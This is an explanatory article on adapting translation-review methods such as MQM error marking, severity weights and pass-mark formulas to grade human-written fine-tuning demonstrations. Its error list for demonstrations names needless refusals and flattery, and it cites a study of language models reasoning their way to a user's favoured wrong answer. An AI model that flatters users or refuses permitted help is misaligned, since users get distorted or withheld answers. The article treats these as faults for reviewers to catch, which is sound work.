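# Using translation quality assessment to grade human-written demonstration data

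## What are demonstrations, and why look to translation for a way to grade them?

Large language models first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this pretraining, a model can continue a passage, but it often fails to answer a question and may just add another one. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations of the behaviour they want, each of which pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. This further training is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method widely known in 2022, and it is still a common early step in building an assistant, usually followed by reinforcement learning.

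People write some demonstrations and models generate others. When a person writes one, someone else has to judge whether it is good enough to train a model on, and projects do this in quite different ways. Translation agencies have had to judge skilled writing for much longer. In translation quality assessment, a reviewer checks a text against agreed requirements. In more formal versions, the reviewer marks each error and weights it by the damage it does, and a fixed rule turns the marks into a score. Whether the same system could grade demonstrations is an open question.

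### How a demonstration teaches a model

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a writer's answer to it. For example, if the prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, a writer might answer, "Air scatters blue light much more strongly than red light. Blue therefore reaches the eye from every part of the sky, not only from the direction of the sun."

In training, the model receives the prompt and then the answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure looks up the probability of the token that the writer actually used, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token a little more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, in a form equivalent to this:

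loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the writer's answer, and P is the model's probability for each token given everything before it. The sum includes only the answer's tokens, and the prompt serves as context. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The formula has no term for whether the writer was right. If the writer had attributed the colour to reflection from the sea, training would have pushed the model towards that claim too, and harder if the model had given it a low probability. Any checking has to happen before the demonstration is used for training.

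It may take only a few demonstrations to teach a model a habit. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish government project whose early models alternated between Polish and English conventions in e-mails, for instance on whether the line after the greeting starts with a capital letter. Fewer than 100 well-written e-mail demonstrations fixed this. Presumably a hundred e-mails with the wrong convention would have taught the models that convention instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also cites a 2023 result by Zhou and colleagues, in which 1,000 carefully curated examples matched more than 50,000 noisy ones.

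### Who writes demonstrations now, and who checks them

Most developers don't release their fine-tuning data, so it is hard to tell how much of it people still write. Pęzik and colleagues surveyed twelve open models and listed the fine-tuning data as available for only two.

The recipes that developers publish rely heavily on models. *Grove MoE* (2025) starts with one to two million examples from human annotation and open-source material, then expands them substantially with model-written data, citing the scarcity and cost of human work. *Motif 3* (2026) draws mainly on existing datasets from the Nemotron family and adds collected and synthetic examples. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used 9.01 million fine-tuning examples from 17 public datasets, several of which already contained answers from other models, and commissioned no new human annotation. The Polish corpus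 is unusual among these because people wrote about 49% of its training examples. The team converted another 44% from existing language resources, and models generated 7%.

Cost explains much of this. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost and found that synthetic data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data closed the gap on helpfulness only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and never closed it on summarization. The study used preference data, in which a judge picks the better of two answers, so its figures do not carry over to demonstrations, though the pressure on budgets probably does.

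People can still supply text that does not sound like a model. Pęzik and colleagues show a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4 that opens with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which no Pole would naturally write. Their case for human writing is stronger on idiom than on test scores. On a benchmark of Polish language and culture, one of their base models scored 22 after fine-tuning on the corpus alone and 56 after continued pretraining on Polish text followed by fine-tuning, so most of that gain came from the pretraining. If human-written demonstrations are now a small and expensive part of the mixture, bought for qualities that models lack, it matters more that each one has those qualities.

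The Polish project is a fair example of how the work is divided. More than 50 graduates wrote prompts and answers under guidelines that covered register, punctuation, layout and how firmly to state a claim. New writers trained for four weeks, and the team met weekly to discuss hard cases. A senior reviewer then read every item and sent back comments on whatever was wrong, but the paper doesn't describe any scoring.

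A more elaborate procedure comes from the VeriGUI Team (2025), in *VeriWeb*, a benchmark of 302 long web-research tasks. Its demonstrations are recordings of people searching the web, 272 steps long on average, and they serve to test models; using them for training is future work. But the team documented its human review in rare detail:

1. One of 30 annotators completes the task without AI tools, at $50 a piece, usually in one to two hours. The annotator must highlight on screen the evidence for each answer.
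2. Two teams of two reviewers examine the recording independently, and neither team sees the other's comments. They check the logic of the search, the accuracy of the answers and compliance with the recording rules.
3. The annotator revises the work in the light of both sets of comments. Most items need no more than two rounds.
4. A reviewer who took no part in the earlier stages makes a final check and admits or rejects the item.

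The two teams also compete for a bonus pool of $20 per review, of which 80% goes to the team with the more thorough and useful comments. This rewards reviewers for finding problems, but it could equally reward them for complaining about trifles, and whoever judges the comments has to tell the difference. The protocol also doesn't weight faults by severity. An item that fails any requirement at the last stage is rejected, so in principle it can be rejected for an unhighlighted answer just as it can for a wrong figure. Such strictness is workable when every task has a fixed, checkable answer, but it would be a poor fit for an e-mail or a piece of advice, where almost any reviewer could find something to improve.

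### How translation handles the same job

A translation agency's clients often cannot read the text they buy, so a client who pays for a Japanese manual may be unable to tell whether the translation is good. The client and the agency therefore agree beforehand on a written specification of who will read the text and for what purpose, which terms to use, and how formal to be. A translator produces the text. A second professional, the reviewer, compares it with the original and the specification, and the agency accepts it, has it corrected, or rejects it.

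*A Tutorial on Translation Quality Evaluation* (2025) is written for people who run such projects but aren't translators. It divides the assessment into stages. Before anyone reads the translation, a project team formalizes the specification, selects a metric and prepares the document. The evaluator then marks the errors, software calculates a rating from the marks, and follow-up comes last. A layperson can do the first and last parts, but the evaluator must be a professional translator.

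Moorkens and Castilho (2026), in *Translation Quality*, report that no definition of a good translation is universally accepted. The industry has tended instead to ask whether a text is fit for its purpose, which also determines how much an error matters. A mistranslation may cause a small misunderstanding in one document and an injury or death in another. They also list inconsistency between human evaluators among the field's persistent problems, so anyone who adopts its methods also takes on their known faults.

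Reviewers can score a text in two ways. Holistic scoring gives one overall verdict, such as 7 out of 10. Analytic scoring judges separate components, such as marked errors, and combines them by a rule. The most widely used analytic system in translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024) describes MQM as having an error typology, which lists the error types reviewers may assign, and a scoring model, which turns the marked errors into a number.

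Suppose the answer about the sky had run to three sentences and named the sea as the cause. A holistic reviewer might give it 4 out of 10. An analytic reviewer would mark the false cause as a serious factual error and the extra sentence as a less serious breach of the prompt, and the scoring rule would convert the two marks into a score. The writer can use the marked errors to correct the answer, but a 4 alone doesn't identify what went wrong.

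That is the main reason to borrow from translation. Writers of demonstrations need to know what to change, and their managers need to see whether a writer's trouble is with facts or with instructions. Comments like those in the Polish project help the writers but are hard to add up across thousands of items. The two fields also work on a similar scale, with skilled people writing a great deal of text under deadlines and other skilled people reading it, which is expensive. Managers in both fields have to defend a pass mark to writers who ask why an answer failed and to customers who ask why one passed, and pointing to specific major errors is a better defence than citing an impression.

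Demonstrations differ from translations in three ways. A demonstration has no source text, so the reviewer must judge the answer against the prompt, the specification and the facts. Many different answers to one prompt may be right, including some that the specification's author did not anticipate. Demonstrations are also used mainly to train a model, which may pick up a habit that a human reader would hardly notice.

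### Would another reviewer say the same?

A decision to pass a demonstration is hard to defend if a second reviewer would have decided differently. Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently independent reviewers judge the same text. The simplest measure, the share of items on which they agree, can mislead because two people judging at random would also agree some of the time. If each passed a random 90% of demonstrations without reading them, they would agree on about 82%.

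Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance level gives 0, and a common minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Two invented cases, each with two reviewers and 100 demonstrations, show how much the correction can matter:

| | Most demonstrations pass | Half pass |
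|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers pass it | 82 | 42 |
| Both reviewers fail it | 2 | 42 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |

In the first case the reviewers almost never fail the same item, even though their job is to fail bad items. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, found low alpha among annotators, medical experts and fact checkers alike, despite moderate to high raw agreement, and traced part of the gap to the way alpha treats common and rare labels. A low alpha may therefore reflect a shortage of bad items as well as careless reviewers. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) chose a different chance-corrected measure because most of their items passed. Alpha is safest to read alongside the raw counts.

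Pęzik and colleagues chose not to calculate agreement because they felt that such scores suit labelling tasks with definite outcomes and do not directly suit e-mails or long dialogues. This is a good objection to comparing writers, since two people who answer the same prompt should produce different text. It is a weaker objection to comparing reviewers, because two people who read the same finished e-mail and decide whether it passes are doing a rating task, however open the prompt was. Without a second reading, nobody can know whether another senior reviewer would have sent back the same items.

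### An untested transfer

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of the whole system for grading translations, from marked errors to a defended pass mark, on human-written demonstrations. Parts of it exist, though. For example, *Donkii* (2023) sorted the errors in a sample of fine-tuning data into six main categories.

The closest precedent in terms of the evaluators' profession is an experiment at Huawei. In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 specialists from a corporate language service, with an average of 11 years' experience and skills that included translation, editing and proofreading. The specialists examined 6,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, a model-written dataset, using nine criteria arranged in tiers. A safety violation capped an answer's score at 40 out of 100, a flaw in a basic quality such as correctness or relevance capped it at 80,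 and only richness and a humane tone could earn the last 20 points. The specialists chose the exact score within these limits, so the scheme falls between analytic and holistic scoring.

The specialists set aside 1,088 items as unsuitable, more than a quarter of them because the subject was outside their expertise (one asked for the chords of an E minor scale). This is a warning against relying on language professionals alone to grade demonstrations. They revised 2,301 of the remaining items, or 47%, and the work took 129 person-days, or about 46 items per person per day. Training a model on the data with these revisions merged back in raised its win rates by 8.4% on average. The gain is evidence that expert rewriting helps, but it does not show whether the scores identified the demonstrations most worth rewriting.

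The record of what the specialists changed is perhaps more useful. In only 6.7% of the revised answers was the main change to correct a factual mistake, a miscalculation or a lapse of common sense. In 43.7%, the main change was to add another angle, an explanation or a missing step in the reasoning. Alpaca's answers averaged just 44 words, and a competent human writer might leave fewer gaps. Still, a translation reviewer finds omissions by checking the source text, which a reviewer of demonstrations doesn't have.

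## How do translation reviewers turn marked errors into a score?

Translation reviewers who work with an error scheme usually mark errors, and a formula calculates the score from them, whereas the specialists who graded Alpaca for Huawei chose the scores themselves. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on several decisions that the client and the agency make before the review starts, and those decisions can determine whether a text passes.

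### From car manuals to an international standard

Until the 1990s, a reviewer typically sent back a general impression, perhaps that the style was clumsy. Agencies then began to use spreadsheets in which reviewers counted errors by category. A popular template was the LISA QA Model, from the Localization Industry Standards Association, a trade body for companies that adapt products for foreign markets. According to TAUS's *The 8 most used standards and metrics for Translation Quality Evaluation*, the model has three severity levels and 20, 25 or 123 error categories, depending on how they are counted. The association became inactive in 2011, but agencies kept using its methods.

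The engineering body SAE International issued SAE J2450 in 2001 for carmakers, who wanted a smaller scheme. It has seven error categories, each with a serious and a minor form, plus numeric weights and two rules for doubtful cases. SAE International's *Translation Quality Metric* (2016) limits the scheme to automotive service information. It doesn't measure style. Mechanics can work from an awkward sentence if the instruction is correct, but the omission makes the scheme unsuitable for owner's manuals or marketing.

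The American Translators Association takes points off for errors in its certification exam. Candidates translate two passages of about 250 words each, and two reviewers assess the work. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* presents the use of two reviewers as a remedy for the small amount of text. Examiners deduct far more points for serious errors than for small ones, but they simply add up the points, as Gladkoff, Han and Gasova explain in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (2025). The examiners don't need to adjust the total for length because the exam's length is fixed.

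Each of these schemes fits one kind of text or one occasion. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) began in 2014, in the EU-funded project QTLaunchPad, as a shared catalogue that users could draw on to build their own schemes. A 2018 draft from W3C's MQM Community Group lists more than 100 error types and recommends checking as few of them as the job requires. The current version, MQM 2.0, has seven top-level dimensions. The volunteer MQM Council maintains it and added a new scoring model in April 2024.

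Two months earlier, the International Organization for Standardization had published ISO 5060, its guidance on evaluating translations. According to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*, experts from more than 30 countries took part in the four-year project and aligned the standard's seven error categories with MQM's. Reviewers trained on one system would probably find the other's scorecards familiar. The standard, formally titled *Translation services* (2024), also has clauses on critical errors, repeated errors, feedback to the translator and dispute resolution. It covers only human evaluation, and ISO kept it as simple as possible so that small agencies and individual translators could use it too.

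### What the client and the agency decide first

An MQM evaluation starts from a specification, which project managers can build from the list of parameters in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025), an American standard. The specification determines what counts as an error, because W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or good translation "according to specifications". If the client has said that style doesn't matter in an internal memo, a clumsy sentence in that memo doesn't lower the score.

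The project manager then chooses error types from MQM's seven dimensions. The definitions below condense those from W3C and from *What is MQM*, a help page by the translation software company Smartling.

| Dimension | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | A term breaks the client's glossary or the usage of the field | "Bonnet" in a car manual whose glossary requires "hood" |
| Accuracy | The translation adds, omits or changes meaning | German "Gift", which means poison, becomes "gift" |
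| Linguistic conventions (formerly fluency) | Grammar, spelling or punctuation is faulty | "They was expecting a report" |
| Style | The wording is grammatical but awkward, or departs from the style guide | A chatty tone in a contract |
| Locale conventions | Dates, numbers or addresses have the wrong local format | "1.500,00" in a price list for American readers |
| Audience appropriateness (formerly verity) | The content doesn't suit the readers or their circumstances | A manual for American drivers puts the steering wheel on the right |
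| Design and markup | Layout or formatting is faulty | A book title lacks its italics |

Accuracy here means only that the translation matches the source, so a faithful translation of a false statement contains no accuracy error. W3C puts factual errors under audience appropriateness, to the extent that MQM covers them.

Most dimensions divide into finer types. Accuracy includes mistranslation, omission and addition, and mistranslation includes false friends such as "Gift". The seven dimensions are enough if a project only needs a score, but training translators may require the finer types.

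Every error type has a weight of 1 by default, but the manager can give some types more weight. A law firm might count accuracy errors double, and an advertiser might double style errors. The client and the agency also agree on how many penalty points they will accept per 1,000 words and how much of the text the reviewer will read, since few clients can afford to have all of it evaluated.

### Marking the errors

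The reviewer marks each stretch of text that contains an error and assigns it a type and a severity level. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* defines four levels, with default points of 0, 1, 5 and 25:

- A neutral mark costs nothing. It covers changes that the reviewer merely prefers and errors that are not the translator's fault, for instance when the client changes a term after delivery.
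- A minor error has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- A major error seriously affects one of these, because it changes or loses significant meaning or because it sits in a prominent place. A spelling mistake that is minor on page forty can be major on the cover.
- A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm, as a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet would.

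Users may change the points, and the case for any particular set of numbers is a separate question.

Reviewers also need a rule for repeated errors. If a translator uses the wrong word for "valve" and the word occurs thirty times, the reviewer could record thirty errors or one. Thirty minor errors would make most texts fail, although the translator made one bad decision and can correct it with a single search. W3C describes an option to count repeats of the same error for less. The parties should agree on the rule before the review, because afterwards each has an interest in how repeats are counted.

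### The arithmetic

Take a translation of 1,200 words in which the reviewer has marked four minor errors and two major ones. All error types have a weight of 1. The client accepts 10 penalty points per 1,000 words and wants that limit to appear as a pass mark of 90 out of 100. The calculation in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* then runs as follows:

1. Absolute penalty total = Σ (number of errors × severity points × type weight) = (4 × 1 × 1) + (2 × 5 × 1) = 14
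2. Per-word penalty = absolute penalty total ÷ words evaluated = 14 ÷ 1,200 = 0.0117
3. Penalty per 1,000 words = per-word penalty × 1,000 = 11.7
4. Raw score = 100 − (100 × per-word penalty) = 98.8
5. Scaling factor = (100 − pass mark) ÷ points allowed per 1,000 words = (100 − 90) ÷ 10 = 1
6. Scaled score = 100 − (penalty per 1,000 words × scaling factor) = 100 − 11.7 = 88.3

The text fails because the reviewer found 14 points, and the client would have accepted only 12 at this length. If the reviewer had called one of the two major errors minor, the total would have been 10 points and the text would have passed comfortably with a score of 91.7. The score is less precise than its decimals suggest, since one judgement about one error can change the result.

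The raw score in step 4 needs no pass mark, and researchers still use it. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for evaluating machine translation, applies the same formula with points of 1, 5 and 25. It also sets the minimum score at zero, because a short text with several bad errors would otherwise get a negative score.

Clients find raw scores hard to interpret because nearly all acceptable texts score just below 100. A buyer of legal translation might accept 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, which is a raw score of 99.5, while a company that translates help pages written by its own users might accept 28 points, or 97.2. Scaling converts both thresholds to the same pass mark, so anyone who handles both kinds of text has only one number to remember. The MQM Council calls this step calibration, though it does not involve training reviewers.

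Scaling also makes the score relative to one client's tolerance for errors. With a pass mark of 90, the 1,200-word text with six errors would score 76.7 for the legal client and 95.8 for the help pages. A manager can therefore compare scores from different projects to see which translations fall short of their clients' requirements, but not which translator writes better.

A text can pass under this formula despite a critical error. Suppose a 5,000-word manual has a single error, a wrong dose that could kill someone. The error's 25 points come to 5 per 1,000 words, so with the settings above the manual scores 95 and passes. Many systems therefore add a rule that one critical error fails the text, whatever its score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of machine translations of the ancient physician Galen, rated the same translations with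 and without such a rule. On expository passages from a treatise that had not been translated before, the ratings revealed unreliable results that the average scores had hidden.

The usual way to set the client's tolerance is to ask how many minor errors, or how many major ones, would still be acceptable in 1,000 words. One organization, whose account appears in an appendix to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, used its own records instead. Its reviewers had been marking errors for years but judging whether each text was acceptable by their overall impression. They had rejected some texts with two or three errors and accepted others with twenty. The organization calculated the average number of errors at which reviewers began to reject texts, tried several sets of weights to see which came closest to that threshold, and tested the best set on live translations. Reviewers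 still report when the score doesn't match their own impression of the text.

This is sensible, but it makes the analytic score less independent of holistic judgement than it looks, because the formula was justified by the impressions it was meant to replace. The organization gained consistency, since the same marks now always lead to the same verdict.

### Why twice the text does not earn twice the errors

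Steps 2 and 3 assume that the acceptable number of error points grows in proportion to length, so if 10 points are acceptable in 1,000 words, 20 are acceptable in 2,000. A large buyer of translations found that its reviewers did not judge texts this way. They would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, which in proportion means seven for a seven-page text, but they wanted to fail the longer text at three or four. The score was too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. Another client avoided the problem by evaluating samples of exactly 1,000 words.

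Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three large companies how many minor errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages, at 250 words a page. The managers were told to answer from professional judgement, without calculating. They were given the page counts in random order and could not see their earlier answers. In all three companies, the managers accepted more errors in longer texts, but the number rose more and more slowly as length increased. At one company, the answers were 2 errors in 2 pages, 5 in 5 pages, 7 in 10 pages and 8 in 20 pages.

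The proposed replacement for the proportional rule is a logarithmic curve:

E(x) = a × ln(1 + bx)

Here E is the number of penalty points allowed in a text of x words, and a and b are constants that set the height and the bend of the curve. Two answers from a client are enough to fix them. If the client accepts 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 points in 250, then a is 3.688 and b is 0.00288. The allowances then compare like this:

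| Words evaluated | Points allowed, proportional rule | Points allowed, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 25.0 | 10.1 |

For this client, the two rules stay within 20% of each other only between 579 and 1,460 words. Outside that range, the choice of rule can easily change the verdict.

The rest of the calculation barely changes. The scaled score is 100 minus 10 times the ratio of points found to points allowed, where 10 is the distance from the pass mark to 100. In the worked example, 14 points were found and 12 were allowed, which gives a score of 88.3. If the client's curve had the same shape as the one above but allowed 10 points in 1,000 words, it would allow 11.0 points in 1,200 words, and the score would fall to 87.3.

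At the company whose answers appear above, a logarithmic curve explained 94% of the variation in seven data points, while a straight line forced through zero explained 4%. A line free to start higher would explain about 78%, but the comparison is still a fair test of the industry's proportional rule, which does start from zero. However, this company's managers allowed exactly one error per page for every length they answered from two to five pages, so their answers contradict the proportional rule only for texts longer than about 1,250 words.

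The theory behind the curve is weaker than the survey. Gladkoff and colleagues appeal to the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people notice an increase in a stimulus less when the stimulus is already strong. By that law, the fifteenth error should bother a reader less than the first, so readers should be more tolerant of long texts with many errors. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* offers a simpler explanation, that readers who have seen several errors start looking for more. Pantcheva (2023), in *Beyond linearity*, reports a matching result from the translation company RWS, where reviewers grew more sensitive to errors as samples got longer.

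Neither rule works for very short texts. The average answer in Alpaca is 44 words long. For an answer of that length, the client who accepts 10 points per 1,000 words would allow 0.44 points under the proportional rule and 0.88 under the curve, so a single misplaced comma would fail it under either rule. Gladkoff and colleagues don't recommend either rule for samples under 250 words, where scores become too uncertain to use.

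### Scoring without a pass mark

Researchers who build machine translation systems, by contrast, want to know which of a dozen systems translates best, and they have no client to ask how many errors are tolerable. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Freitag and colleagues, adapted MQM for them. MQM allows this because its vocabulary of error types is fixed but its scoring method is only a suggestion. Since 2021, the Conference on Machine Translation, the field's main annual competition, has tested automatic metrics against human MQM ratings.

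In this variant, the reviewer works through the text in segments, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and marks each error with a category and as major or minor. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) gives the usual penalties as 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 25 for a segment that is not a translation. A minor punctuation error carries a penalty of only 0.1, as Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues note in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). According to *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), a segment's score runs from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst, and the researchers average the scores when several reviewers have marked the same segment. A system's score is the average over all its segments.

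If the 1,200 words of the earlier example made up 60 segments and none of the minor errors concerned punctuation, the 14 points would come to 0.23 per segment. Reviewers can use this score to tell whether one system did better than another on the same material, but not whether either is good enough to publish.

The researchers' scoring is simpler because every system translates the same segments, so they don't have to adjust for length, and because they don't have to argue about pass marks. However, scores from different texts are hard to compare. A segment with two major errors gets 10 points. Kocmi and colleagues point out that if the same source and translation appeared twice in one segment, the score would double to 20, although the quality would be the same. They also describe a German translation in which one misunderstanding spoiled two separate words. The reviewer marked both, so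 a formula would have counted the mistake twice.

### Letting the reviewer set the score

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) to avoid these problems. The reviewer highlights every error in the translation and labels it major or minor, but doesn't classify it by type. Missing words can't be highlighted, so the reviewer marks omissions with a special tag. With the marks still on the screen, the reviewer then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. No formula connects the marks to the score, but marking errors first is meant to make the reviewer look closely before judging.

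This puts ESA between analytic and holistic scoring. In the German example, the reviewer marked the single misunderstanding twice but was free to count it as one fault when giving the segment its score of 70.

To test ESA, Kocmi and colleagues used English-to-German translations by twelve systems and one human, with 207 segments from each. They compared the resulting rankings with the one that the Conference on Machine Translation had already obtained from MQM. Of the 78 possible pairs of translations, ESA put 74 in the same order as the conference. A new round of MQM by ten experienced professionals also matched on 74, while an older method, in which reviewers gave a score without marking anything, matched on 69. The ESA reviewers were bilingual speakers and translators, who cost less than MQM specialists and worked faster.

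The researchers also calculated scores from the ESA reviewers' marks alone, counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Agreement fell by four pairs, to 70 out of 78. The difference is small, but it suggests that the reviewers' scores contained information that their marks did not. The reviewers may have noticed faults they didn't highlight, or judged the combined effect of two errors better than a fixed rule could. The calculated scores also clustered near zero, while the reviewers' own scores spread across the scale, which makes it easier to tell fairly good segments apart.

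In an appendix, *Error Span Annotation* reports that the reviewers' scores followed the number of errors in a segment more closely than the number of errors relative to its length. People don't seem to divide by the word count as the per-word formula does, at least for passages of a sentence or a paragraph.

ESA does not record error types, so an agency manager cannot see what kinds of errors a translator makes unless someone goes back and classifies the marks. ESA scores also cannot be recalculated, because a reviewer assigns them directly. If a client decides that terminology matters twice as much as before, an agency using MQM can change one weight and rescore every text in its archive in a few seconds, whereas an agency using ESA would need a reviewer to read them all again.

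## Which kinds of error should reviewers mark in a demonstration?

To mark errors by type, reviewers need a list of types, and MQM's list assumes that there is a source text. If an answer wrongly attributes the colour of the sky to the sea, the mistake is not an accuracy error in MQM's sense, because there is no source text to compare the answer with.

Reviewers have to check a demonstration against the prompt, the writing guidelines and the facts instead of a source text. This is harder than following a source sentence by sentence, partly because the facts aren't all in one document. The prompt and the guidelines can also conflict, for instance when a user asks for a bare yes or no and the guidelines require a warning about medicines. Unless the project decides beforehand which prevails, one reviewer will mark the missing warning as an error and another will mark the warning itself.

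### What carries over from MQM

W3C's 2018 draft labels each error type as applying to source texts, translations or both, which gives a rough test of which types will carry over to demonstrations. A type that applies to source texts can't depend on a comparison with an original, so it should also work for a demonstration. Grammar, ambiguity and internal inconsistency pass this test, but addition and false friends don't. The test wrongly excludes awkward style, which the draft lists for translations alone, although people also write awkwardly in their own language.

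Applied to the seven dimensions, with some judgement, the test gives this result:

| MQM dimension | What happens to it | In a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic conventions | Carries over unchanged | Grammar, spelling and punctuation |
| Terminology | Carries over | The guidelines or the usage of the field replace the client's glossary, so "deduct" for "debit" is still an error in a financial answer |
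| Style | Carries over | The project's guidelines replace the client's style guide |
| Locale conventions | Carries over if the locale is clear | Dates, currencies and units should suit the user's country |
| Accuracy | Needs a new definition | Truth, obedience to the prompt and completeness become separate questions |
| Audience appropriateness | Needs a wider definition | It has to cover advice that would harm or fail the user |
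| Design and markup | Mostly drops out | Fonts and margins disappear, while lists, headings and links remain |

When a prompt supplies a text to summarize, rewrite or translate, accuracy means faithfulness to that text, as it does in translation assessment. A summary of a mistaken article should report the article's claims without correcting them, and the reviewer can check the summary against the article.

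Audience appropriateness is a small part of translation review. W3C's *MQM Top Level (October 2020)* gives it only one subtype, for references that readers from another culture won't understand. The 2018 draft had several more, and they may be the most useful part of MQM for demonstrations. Two of them cover faults that have nothing to do with translation: repair instructions that damage the device and could injure the reader, and a procedure for restarting a diesel generator that leaves out a crucial step.

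Adapting MQM to a new kind of text is normal practice. *MQM-Chat* (2025) reduced it to seven error types for translated chat messages, including three new ones: ambiguity, buzzwords or loanwords, and inconsistency within a dialogue. Demonstrations need a larger change because, unlike translated chat messages, they have no source text.

### Errors that translators rarely make

A translator doesn't choose what to say, and isn't responsible for whether the source is true. The writer of a demonstration is responsible for both, which opens the way to at least seven kinds of error that MQM lacks or barely covers:

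- A false claim contradicts the facts, or a text that the prompt supplies.
- An unmet instruction is a failure to do what the prompt or the guidelines explicitly require, such as three sentences where the user asked for two.
- Faulty reasoning draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasons given.
- A needless refusal withholds help that the specification allows, as when an answer won't explain how a vaccine works because the writer isn't a doctor.
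- Unsafe help is help that the specification forbids even when it is correct, such as a method for getting into someone else's phone.
- Flattery praises the user or the user's ideas without grounds.
- False confidence presents something uncertain as settled.

Some subjects need finer error types. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) lists errors such as fabricated citations, findings credited to the wrong paper, and failures to combine the results of several papers. These would be useful subtypes for a project that commissions answers about research, but could be left out of one that commissions e-mails.

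Flattery is the hardest of the seven to define. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) studied how language models reason their way to a wrong answer that the user favours. Its categories include miscalculations, overlooked conditions in the question, forced justifications, and conclusions that contradict the reasoning. Any of these can also occur without flattery, so the annotators were told to look for the "pivot point" where the reasoning starts to shift towards the user's view. Annotators can do this when the reasoning is written out and they know which answer the user favours.

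A reviewer usually can't tell from the finished demonstration whether the writer agreed with a false opinion out of politeness or ignorance. It seems safer to mark the agreement as a false claim and use the flattery label only for unearned praise, which the reviewer can see in the text.

### What experts found in older training data

Most published lists of errors describe mistakes that models make in their answers, although Baiamonte and colleagues attached error labels to their grades in *Multi-SFT*. *Donkii* is an early attempt to build a list from fine-tuning data itself. It examined the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), Super-Natural Instructions and Alpaca. People made the first two by using templates to convert existing research datasets into prompts and answers. Those answers averaged only 9 and 6 words, respectively, even shorter than Alpaca's, so the study provides little evidence about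 long answers by skilled writers.

The researchers looked for errors in a different way in each dataset:

- In P3, they ranked the tasks by how improbable a model found the answers, and inspected the top 20 by hand. They found empty answers, wrong answers, and prompts that had lost essential context. They then corrected these tasks and planted similar errors on purpose, so that they could test detection methods on a known number.
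- In Super-Natural Instructions, they compared each task before and after its final peer review. Answers had changed in 455 of 1,613 tasks. For 17 of these, the experts all agreed that at least 90% of the changed items contained an error.
- In Alpaca, they took 300 items that were missing from a version cleaned by volunteers and paired each with the most similar item in the cleaned version. Three researchers judged which of the two was better without knowing where either came from. They ended with 146 faulty items.

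The errors fell into six categories, and the counts show how the faulty Alpaca items divided among them:

| Category | What it covers | Faulty Alpaca items |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Technical debris, such as "No input required" in the input field | 77 |
| Model-modality mismatch | Items that need an image, a table or a web search | 29 |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | False or dated facts and wrong sums | 14 |
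| Incorrect output | Answers that are empty, ungrammatical or off the instruction | 13 |
| Underspecified input | Prompts that are unclear or lack necessary information | 13 |
| Formatting | Missing spaces and similar damage | 0 |

Only 27 of the 146 items belong to the two categories for wrong answers. More than half are noise, which a careful human writer would seldom produce, so the proportions for human-written demonstrations would probably be quite different. The researchers also left out toxicity, invented content and safety, which they thought needed specialized work. The list has no category for flattery or needless refusal either.

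The three experts labelled each item alone and then discussed it, and an Alpaca item counted as faulty only if all three agreed. They chose discussion over a majority vote because even experts missed crucial details and changed their minds when they talked. For example, a reader could easily miss the error in one Alpaca answer, which correctly adds five numbers to get 34 but then divides by 5 and gives 6.4 instead of 6.8. In a vote, two experts who missed the error would outvote the one who noticed it. The drawback of discussion is that the team could not reliably estimate how far the experts agreed.

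Under the guidelines, the experts were to be lenient. They were to treat the two items as equal if they were unsure whether something was an error or felt that a preference was subjective. They were also to judge only the answer, since it wasn't clear whether a poor prompt with a good answer helps or harms training. However, faults under the same guidelines included noise in the prompt and instructions that nobody could interpret.

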